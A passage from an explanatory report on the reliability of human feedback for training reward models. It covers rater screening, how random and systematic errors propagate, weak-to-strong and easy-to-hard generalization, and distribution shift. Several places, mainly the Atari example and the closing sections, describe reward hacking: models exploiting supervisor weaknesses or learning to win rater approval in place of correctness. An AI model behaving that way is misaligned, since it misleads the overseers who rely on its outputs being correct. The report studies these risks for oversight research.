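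Reviewers later accepted 87% of the internal group's conversations and 69% of the external group's. The external company had already rejected 309 of its workers' 800 conversations, so about 42% of the original 800 would have passed both checks if the reviewed sample was typical. But the reviewers were the internal workers, so they were partly judging their own group's work by standards they had discussed with the researchers.

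The groups also differed in experience and pay. Most internal workers had at least five years' experience, while most of the external workers who answered a survey had less than three. Internal workers earned an hourly wage, but external workers earned money only for accepted conversations, which rewarded speed. Between the pilot and the main task, the researchers improved the instructions and added hints and a checklist to the software. Some of each group's progress may therefore have come from a more structured task rather than from practice or feedback. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment.

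Practice alone did not teach everyone the procedure. Of ten external workers who reported writing more than 100 conversations, three still described the steps in the wrong order, while all seven internal workers described them correctly. In the study by Chen and colleagues, teaching assistants who had worked on the course for longer did not write better feedback (r = −0.05), though nine assistants are too few to rule out a benefit.

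### Better raters or fewer weak ones?

A project's average accuracy can rise because its raters learn or because its weaker raters leave. Suppose five of ten raters are right 80% of the time and the other five 60%, for an average of 70%. If the project drops the weaker five, the average rises to 80% even though nobody has improved. If feedback makes all ten raters 10 points more accurate, the average also rises to 80%, but the project keeps its whole workforce and can expect to train new raters too. A project that relies on dropping weaker raters must keep screening applicants.

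OpenAI's project on Reddit summaries used both feedback and dismissals, so its agreement figures can't show how much each contributed.

Short screening tests also let in some raters by luck. About 15% of people who are right 70% of the time will answer at least nine of ten test questions correctly. They will still be right only 70% of the time on later work, so their standards could seem to have slipped.

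To separate the benefit of feedback from the benefit of selection, a project could hire one group of raters, randomly choose half to receive feedback, and keep everyone until the end, including those it would normally dismiss. It would then test them all on new items with gold labels, so that raters couldn't score well by remembering answers from their feedback. The difference between the two halves would measure the benefit of feedback. To measure the benefit of selection, the project could look only at the half that had no feedback and compare the raters it would have kept with that whole half.

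## Whether feedback carries over to new tasks

Developers collect feedback on some tasks and rely on it for others. A rater who passed a screening test starts on new work, a reward model scores answers on subjects missing from its training data, and a chatbot trained on questions whose answers people can check gets questions whose answers they can't. Success at one of these steps doesn't guarantee success at the next. Careful raters can produce a reward model that misjudges answers about history, and one that works for school chemistry may fail on research chemistry.

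### From a qualification test to the real work

Suppose two raters are each right on about 95% of easy items, but one is right on about 80% of hard items and the other on about 55%. Both will score about 19 on a qualification test with 20 easy questions. If half of the real work is hard, the stronger rater will be right about 87.5% of the time and the weaker one about 75%. The test accurately measures their care and basic knowledge, but not their skill on hard items, which is where they differ.

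Adding five hard questions would help a little, but the weaker rater would still match or beat the stronger one on them about 29% of the time, compared with about 6% with 20 hard questions. Accuracy in one subject may not predict accuracy in another, so a test that covers several subjects needs enough questions on each and has to be long.

In the studies above, passing a test did not make raters equally reliable on every task. HREF's raters had all passed a test on easy pairs, but their agreement varied widely between types of task. The QuALITY readers made many mistakes despite passing a practice round, and OpenAI's screened raters for InstructGPT agreed with each other no more often than the held-out raters. But these results describe whole groups, so they don't show whether the people with the best test scores also did the best work later.

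A developer could check whether raters' test scores predict their accuracy on real work by mixing gold-labelled items into that work and comparing the two, separately for each subject. If the project hired only people who scored nine or ten out of ten, the correlation would be low even for a good test, because their scores would hardly differ.

### How random and systematic errors affect training

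Suppose a share p of raters would prefer answer A if nobody made mistakes, and a share ε of all verdicts then flips at random. The share of verdicts for A in the data is

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

With p = 0.90 and ε = 0.2, q is 0.72 + 0.02, or 0.74. The fitted Bradley-Terry reward difference falls from 2.20 to 1.05, but A still scores higher, as it would for any ε below 0.5. The margin over an even split shrinks from 40 percentage points to 24, so the developer needs roughly 2.8 times as many comparisons to establish the order with the same confidence. A developer who knows ε can recover p from q, because p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε). These effects are mild for such a severe error rate, since flipping 20% of verdicts is equivalent to having 40% of raters choose at random.

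Systematic errors can reverse the order, as in the background section's example, and more data then makes the wrong result more likely. If 60% of raters favour a persuasive wrong answer on a hard item, a majority of 25 raters will choose it about 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 raters will choose it about 98% of the time.

The developer may not notice, because developers usually test a reward model by checking whether it predicts verdicts it wasn't trained on. If the same raters supply those verdicts, the verdicts will contain the same mistakes. Suppose 80% of the test items are easy, and 90% of raters judge them correctly. The other 20% are hard, and 60% of raters choose the persuasive wrong answer.

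| What the reward model prefers | Matches the raters' test labels | Ranks the answers correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer on every item | 80% | 100% |
| The correct answer on easy items, the persuasive one on hard items | 84% | 80% |

The developer would pick the worse reward model. Training also favors copying the raters if the model can tell hard items from easy ones. A model that gives the correct answer the same advantage on every item has an average loss of at least 0.50, while one that copies the raters' habits on both types of item can reduce it to 0.39. If all the errors were random, the model that always ranks answers correctly would still score higher on the test. A separate test with gold labels on hard items would reveal the problem, but only if somebody can supply them.

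### Small models in place of raters

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied flawed labels using a small model in place of human raters. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new items, and trained a much larger model on those labels. All the models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The large model could copy the small model's mistakes, or it could do better by using what it had already learned from text.

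The researchers measured the outcome as

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model trained on correct labels. With a supervisor at 60%, a student at 70% and a ceiling of 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|
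| 22 language benchmarks | Often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the two models were close in size |
| Comparisons used for ChatGPT's reward models | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but their poorest result was on the task closest to RLHF. The "correct" labels for that task were also people's choices, so the 10% measures how well the student recovered those choices, not the truth. Random errors in the choices would shrink the top and bottom of the fraction by the same proportion and leave it unchanged, but a systematic error would lower the score of any student that avoided it.

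Some changes to training helped. On the language benchmarks, rewarding the large model for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% when the two models were furthest apart in size. For the ChatGPT comparisons, Burns and colleagues first trained the large model on the text of the answers without any preferences, which added 10 to 20 percentage points. Stopping training at the best moment as well brought the total to 30–40%, but they found that moment by checking against the correct labels, which a developer who needed this method would not have.

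A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also identifies long training as a risk, because the student starts to fit its supervisor's errors. It derives limits on the student's accuracy that depend on how accurate and well calibrated the supervisor is. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student improves on its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree. This result depends heavily on those assumptions, since a student can also disagree by being wrong where its supervisor was right.

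### Mistakes that a student can copy

Burns and colleagues also compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different kinds of errors. On a set of science questions, they built supervisors that used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's judgments exactly. The student was barely more accurate than its supervisor. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random until they were as accurate as the supervisor's, the student became much more accurate than the labels. This fits the calculation above, in which only random errors cancel.

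In the most extreme test, each question included the small model's verdict. Students recovered about 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. The confidence method also failed in most cases, recovering about 5% instead of 80%.

It matters, then, whether a large model can easily copy human mistakes. In the main experiments, larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller students. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human errors, because language models learn from human writing and may be very good at predicting what people will say. The confidence method could then backfire too, because if a model has absorbed a popular misconception, greater confidence in its own predictions would strengthen that misconception.

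The small models also made mistakes for a different reason. They lacked ability, while the raters in earlier sections ran out of time, believed invented statistics or relied on easy tests. Burns and colleagues also stopped after training the reward model, so no system could adapt its answers to the supervisor's weaknesses, and the rise in false approvals that Wen and colleagues found could not have appeared. Burns and colleagues suggest checking the analogy by having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise a strong model.

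### Reward models on unfamiliar subjects

Even with perfect raters, a reward model can learn the wrong reason for their choices. Liu and colleagues describe a simple reward model that adds up an answer's weighted features. Comparisons can determine only the combinations of weights that affect reward differences in the data. Suppose the better answer in every training pair is one unit more correct and one unit more detailed. Three quite different reward models then fit the data equally well, but they disagree on a new subject where the correct answer is brief and the wrong one is detailed.

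| Weight on correctness | Weight on detail | Chance of preferring the better answer in training | Chance of preferring the correct, brief answer in the new subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

To determine which weights are right, the developer would need some training pairs in which the more correct response is less detailed. More pairs like the existing ones would not be enough, however many were added.

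Applying feedback to new tasks involves distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) distinguishes prompt shift, where the questions change, from response shift, where the questions are similar but the answers come from a different source, such as a newer model.

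In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured both with OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries. They tested a reward model trained on the English data after translating the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
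|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

Changing the summaries did more harm than changing the posts. The reward model also became overconfident about the translated summaries, so its confidence would have been a poor warning. However, this tested a new language rather than a new subject, and machine translation may have removed some of the stylistic differences that raters had originally cared about.

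In another test, the researchers randomly replaced, deleted or inserted words in the posts. Accuracy fell less than they expected, even when the posts had become completely random text. Checking whether a summary is faithful to a post requires reading the post, so this reward model was probably scoring summaries largely by how they looked. Scoring them this way might carry over quite well to new subjects and still be useless for catching false summaries.

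LeVine and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar items by looking for pairs in which both answers received low rewards. Given one ordinary pair and one with a translated post and translated summaries, this method picked out the translated pair 77% of the time. When only the post was translated, it succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method would also tend to flag familiar questions with two bad answers.

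Response shift happens even if the subject never changes, because training alters the answers. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives an early example from Atari games. The researchers stopped updating a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its real game score collapsed.

### Recent tests on new subjects

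Recent results are mixed and depend heavily on how different the new subject is from the old ones. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward model that learned to judge individual steps in mathematical solutions. The model's ability carried over to physics and chemistry, which use similar calculations, but it did significantly worse in psychology and history. The survey concludes that existing reward models generalise poorly.

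*Divergent Paths* (2026) tests a reward model that predicts whether an AI agent's attempt at a task will succeed, looking separately at new agents and new sets of tasks. Accuracy is measured as the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure. For an agent missing from the training data, accuracy was 0.795 after training on one other agent's attempts and 0.835 after training on two, close to the figure of about 0.86 for familiar agents. On unfamiliar sets of tasks, the reward model did no better than a version without this training, and sometimes did worse. Adding more sets of tasks to the training data didn't fix this. It therefore seems easier for a reward model to learn from variety in agents than from variety in tasks.

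*RM-OPD* (2026) trained a reward model on three specialist subjects and then tested it on chat and writing. Its accuracy on ordinary chat rose from 59.4% to 61.0%. Compared with a model trained by a more conventional method, it scored 5 to 7 points higher at picking the best of several pieces of creative or professional writing, but 2.8 points lower at comparing pairs of creative texts. The specialist training evidently helped only a little with judging chat and writing.

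*MemReward* (2026) reports the most favourable figures. Its system stores past questions and answers and predicts the reward for a new answer from similar stored ones. The developers supplied correct labels for only 20% of the training questions. On three sets of mathematics and everyday reasoning questions left out of the reward predictor's training, the resulting language models scored within 0.23 and 0.75 points of models trained with all the correct labels. These labels came from answer keys, so the result shows that a limited amount of correct feedback can carry over to new questions, but it doesn't show that feedback from unreliable raters would. The method also works only when new questions resemble stored ones.

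### From easy questions to hard ones

If raters can't judge hard items, a developer might collect feedback only on easy ones and hope that what the model learns carries over to the hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this idea with language models and four sets of questions, from school science to general-knowledge puzzles. They sorted the questions by difficulty in several ways, including school grade and number of reasoning steps. Then they trained models on either easy or hard questions and tested them only on hard ones.

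They calculated how much of the benefit of hard training data the easy data could provide:

supervision gap recovered = (trained on easy − untrained) / (trained on hard − untrained)

Easy data usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap, but the share fell when the examples were much easier than the test questions. For college science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

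Training on easy questions could even work better than training on hard ones. When 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, models trained on easy questions did better on hard questions than models trained on hard questions did. The researchers varied only the error rate. If raters also consistently preferred persuasive wrong answers, hard labels would probably be even less useful.

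Hase and colleagues suggest that the training draws out knowledge the model already has, which would explain why as few as ten examples can work. They can't rule out that some of the success came simply from the test questions and answers being in the models' original training text.

Those models answered the questions themselves, whereas Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested whether a reward model trained on easier problems could judge answers to harder ones. They trained it on competition mathematics problems at levels 1 to 3 of five difficulty levels, partly with people's verdicts on each step of a solution, and then used it to judge solutions at levels 4 and 5.

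The reward model helped choose the best of many attempted solutions, and it helped more on hard problems. This makes sense because a long solution often consists of steps no harder than those in a short one, so a reward model that has learned to spot algebra mistakes can spot them in solutions of any length. The reward model may not help when a problem is hard because solving it requires an unusual idea.

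Using the reward model to train another model helped less. With the human-labelled steps, accuracy rose from 28.2% to 45.4% on easy problems but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on hard ones. The published percentages imply that the test had about 260 hard problems, so the trained model solved about seven more. With a different dataset, one training method raised accuracy on hard problems from 14.9% to 16.0%, while another lowered it to 10.7%. Sun and colleagues emphasise that their best model beat an earlier one trained on all levels. The overall scores were 34.0% and 33.0%, a difference of five problems out of 500.

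Programming gave somewhat better results. When a reward model trained on introductory problems picked the best of 16 programs for each problem, the share of interview-level problems solved rose to 10.7%, from 6.0% with a single program. On 100 competition problems, the number solved rose from one to three.

### Hard for people or hard for models?

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a less hopeful conclusion. They estimated the difficulty of questions in six sets from the results of more than 4,000 language models on each set, using the Bradley-Terry formula with a model's ability and a question's difficulty in place of the two rewards. They divided each set into ten levels, trained seven models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels. At more distant levels, accuracy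 sometimes fell below where it was before training, whether the model had trained on easy questions or hard ones.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kordi and colleagues found that the questions people consider hard are often not the ones models get wrong. If so, a set of questions that are easy for people still covers much of the range of difficulty for a model, and the model doesn't have to generalize as far. Difficulty for people is what matters for feedback, because it determines which items raters can label correctly. The good results of Hase and colleagues may therefore be real and useful, but depend on people and models finding different questions hard.

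Other differences could also matter. Kordi and colleagues used models that had already learned to follow instructions, which leaves less to gain from further training. A single difficulty level in their smallest set had only about 75 questions, and training repeatedly on so few could make a model worse, however easy or hard the questions were.

Training a model on tasks that people find easy doesn't guarantee that it will improve on the hardest ones. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles. The models improved on average and on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before, or slightly worse.

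### What would justify optimism

The hopeful view is that raters only have to indicate which of a model's existing abilities they want it to use, rather than teach it new ones, and that a modest number of reliable judgments may be enough. The results on easy data and the large gains over weak supervisors support this view. It would also make raters' work much simpler, since they could skip any item they can't judge. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* lists this among current proposals but describes its practicality as unclear.

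The proposal is easiest to apply where hard tasks have easy counterparts with the same standard of correctness, as in mathematics. Research plans may not have such counterparts. A layperson can reject a medical trial with no comparison group, and a reward model trained on such verdicts could learn to penalize obvious flaws. But it would have little basis for choosing between two competent plans, where what matters most is which idea will work. Most of the encouraging experiments used questions with known answers, partly because researchers need those answers to measure success.

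A more basic objection, which applies even to mathematics, is that a model may learn to predict raters' approval instead of learning to be correct. Raters nearly always approve the correct answer on easy items, so the two kinds of model will behave alike throughout training, just as the weights on correctness and detail did in the earlier example. They differ only on items where raters are wrong, so adding more easy items can't rule out this danger, which Burns and colleagues discuss.

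Developers could test for useful transfer by collecting items that most raters are known to get wrong and for which experts or later events have established the right answer. These could include code with inserted bugs and health questions about common medical misconceptions. Developers would leave these items out of training, then check whether the trained model's answers match the raters' answers or the correct ones. Correct answers on many such items across several subjects would be much better evidence of useful transfer than high agreement with the original raters.
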